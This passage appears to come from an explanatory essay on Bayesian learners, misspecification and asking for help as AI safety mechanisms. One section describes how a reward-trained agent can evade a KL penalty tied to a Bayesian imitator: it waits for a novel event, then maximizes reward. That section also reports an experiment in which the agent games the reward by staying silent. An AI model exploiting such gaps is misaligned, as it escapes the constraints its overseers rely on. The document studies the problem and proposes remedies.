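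*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a broader system called Scientist AI, which would help with research and could serve as a guardrail but wouldn't act as an agent. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, argues that such a system should allow any explanation that the data don't contradict. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said it would be trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior for questions in natural language. He also thinks developers could use the predictor to build an agent with similar guarantees.

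The most recent safety case is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by Bengio's team. It argues separately that the predictor would be accurate and that it would be safe, and it derives a bound on harm. The argument for accuracy depends on assumptions about engineering and about what statements mean. LawZero, the nonprofit that released the work, says in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), that the aim is an AI that makes honest predictions without goals of its own.

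The 2024 theorem is hard to turn into a working guardrail because nobody can calculate the exact posterior over theories of the world. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate it, but acknowledge that an agent might find actions whose risk the network underestimates. The network would learn by gradient descent, so it could misgeneralize about which theories are still plausible.

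### When the true hypothesis is missing

All these guarantees can fail under misspecification, even when the learner's mistake looks harmless. Grünwald and van Ommen demonstrated this with a simple prediction problem in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014; revised version in *Bayesian Analysis*, 2017). They tossed a fair coin for each data point. On heads, they chose x at random between −1 and 1, and y was random noise around zero. On tails, both x and y were exactly zero. The best prediction for y is therefore a flat line at zero.

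In one version, the learner's hypotheses ranged from a flat line to polynomials of degree 50, and its prior gave the flat line substantial weight. Its only false assumption was that the noise was equally large everywhere. As the data accumulated, the posterior moved towards more complex curves that predicted worse, even though the points at exactly zero lie on the correct line and should have helped. When the researchers left out those points, the same method did very well.

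More data usually corrects a bad prior, but it generally can't correct a misspecified model, as Jewson (2026) explains in the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*. The learner's stated uncertainty also becomes unreliable, so a range that should contain the right value 95% of the time may contain it much less often. An agent with a misspecified model could report a probability of 0.999 when 0.9 would be accurate, and so fail to ask.

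One remedy is to make the learner trust each example less, by multiplying each log-likelihood ratio in the log-odds rule by a number η below 1. In one run with 100 points, Grünwald and van Ommen's method for choosing η from the data gave a value of about 0.4, and the predictions were good again. This lowers sample efficiency. A learner that assumes 1% of its examples are mislabelled needs four discriminating examples to overturn a 20-bit lead, but eight with η at 0.4. The remedy also leaves the prior unchanged, so the file-deleting agent's bad prior would be harder to correct. Jewson adds that a single value of η can't in general correct the uncertainty about every quantity in a model.

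Grünwald and van Ommen constructed their data to expose the problem, and they say researchers still need to find out how often it arises in practice. But misspecification itself is nearly universal, and Jewson notes that even very complex models don't rule it out.

### Possibilities that the data never test

A Bayesian learner can also go wrong when its hypotheses include a good one. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) studied Bayesian neural networks, which treat each setting of the weights as a hypothesis and average the predictions of many settings. On images like those in training, a Bayesian network was over five percentage points more accurate than an ordinary one with the same design. On heavily pixelated versions, the Bayesian network was right 44% of the time and the ordinary network 69%.

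Their explanation is easiest to see with pictures of handwritten digits, in which the corners are always black. A black pixel has a value of zero, so the weights attached to it have no effect on the training predictions. The Bayesian learner therefore learns nothing about those weights from the data, and they keep the random values that the prior allows. If noise later brightens the corners, the network multiplies the new pixel values by these random weights and passes the result on. Ordinary training includes a mild penalty on large weights, which pushes the unused ones towards zero, so brighter corners have little effect on the network's predictions.

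The ordinary network kept only one hypothesis and still generalized better, because its inductive bias was to ignore anything the training data gave no evidence about. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the Bayesian network became less confident on the corrupted images. If it did, the drop in confidence could have triggered a request for help, but a person would see no ambiguity in a digit with specks in the corner. Disagreement between hypotheses is a useful warning only if they differ about things that matter. Izmailov and colleagues improved the results with a prior that keeps weights small in directions along which the training images hardly vary.

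### Assuming that the teacher is helping

A learner may also miss an ambiguity because it assumes too much about its teacher, like the children who stopped exploring a toy after a lesson. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that watches someone walk to a destination and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, a person who is just trying to get there walks on the grass half the time, while a person who is trying to teach the robot always does, to show this.

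Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is off limits, then sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes she is just walking, it raises that probability to 67%, but if it assumes she is teaching, it becomes certain. A robot that assumes she is teaching when she is just walking therefore treats an ambiguous example as conclusive and has no reason to ask.

Milli and Dragan prove that, in any task where the person and the robot want the same outcome, a literal robot with a person who is teaching does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching from a person who isn't. A person who teaches adapts her behaviour to the literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as a person who doesn't. And a person who isn't teaching does at least as well with a literal robot, which interprets her correctly, as with one that expects teaching.

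They also tested the robots on the behaviour of sixty people who moved through grids of coloured tiles, some of which cost points. The robot that expected teaching did worse with people who weren't teaching, as the proof predicts. It even did slightly worse with people who *were* trying to teach, although that difference could be due to chance. Milli and Dragan suspect this is because people vary too much in how they teach. Having the robot estimate how much each person was teaching made no difference.

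A learner that expects its examples to be chosen helpfully trades safety for sample efficiency. It learns more from each example, but it draws stronger false conclusions when the examples weren't chosen to help.

### When another system exploits the uncertainty

Keeping many hypotheses open can itself create a danger if a different system chooses the actions. Developers often train a language model to earn rewards while penalizing it for departing from a base model, which has learned to imitate human text. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

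$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

where π(a) and β(a) are the probabilities that the trained agent and the base model give to a course of action a. With natural logarithms, always doing something that the base model would do once in 22,000 times costs about 10 units.

If the base model were an exact copy of a trusted person, the agent could never do anything she would never do, because the penalty would be infinite. But *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this protection may fail if the base model is a Bayesian imitation of her, because a good Bayesian imitator gives some probability to any behaviour it hasn't ruled out.

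One hypothesis is that the person behaves normally until some simple event happens for the first time, and then does whatever earns the most reward. This takes Δ more bits to describe than the ordinary hypothesis. Until the event occurs, it fits the person's behavior equally well, so it keeps at least 2^−Δ times as much weight. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then maximize its reward for a total penalty of roughly Δ bits, even if the person would never act that way. More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Unlike the malign-prior argument, this one doesn't need a hypothesis that contains a schemer, because the agent exploiting the imitator is outside it.

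Cohen and colleagues looked for signs of this in Mixtral, an openly available language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral was both the student and the base model. With a total penalty of up to 20 units allowed, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and its empty replies earned a neutral score. Once the silence had begun, Mixtral assigned a high probability to more silence, so continuing it added very little to the agent's penalty. Another language model judged the original Mixtral teacher better than the trained agent in 88.7% of comparisons. The experiment shows an agent exploiting a simple behaviour to which the imitator still gave some probability, but the systems were too weak to test the full theorem.

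Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to use the imitator that asks for help as the base model. As long as the true model of the trusted person stays in its leading set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than she would, so staying close to the imitator is at least as strict a requirement as staying close to her. Nobody has yet found a practical way to build this imitator at the scale of a language model. A group of separately trained models might approximate the leading set, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this approach where a mistake could be catastrophic.

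### Do language models recognize ambiguity?

A language model doesn't provide a list of hypotheses with weights, but a developer can ask it the same question several times and see whether the answers differ. However, Lee and colleagues, whose method looks for inputs on which programs disagree, note that repeated samples from the most powerful language models often produce programs that do much the same thing. They got more variety by having the model first list different algorithms and then turn each into a program, which also increased the number of tasks with at least one correct program. Ten identical answers are therefore weak evidence that the examples have only one reading, because the model may be able to produce another if asked.

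Once a learner has identified the alternatives, it can resolve the ambiguity with few questions. If each answer eliminates half of the remaining hypotheses, ten questions are enough to reduce a thousand to one. But Lee and colleagues' method, like the others, assumes that a correct hypothesis is among the candidates.

Thinking for longer may not reveal the alternatives either, judging by o3's results on grid puzzles. But the researchers asked for only one rule per puzzle, so o3 may have considered others without reporting them.

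A direct test would give a model examples that fit two rules, then new cases, some where the rules agree and some where they differ. A good learner would ask only about the cases where they differ. If that is one case in ten and each question carries a penalty of 0.5, asking every time gives an average penalty of 0.5 per case, while asking only when the rules differ gives 0.05. The test could also ask the model how probable it thinks each rule is. Among the rules it rates at 90%, about nine in ten should be the ones that the people who chose the examples intended.
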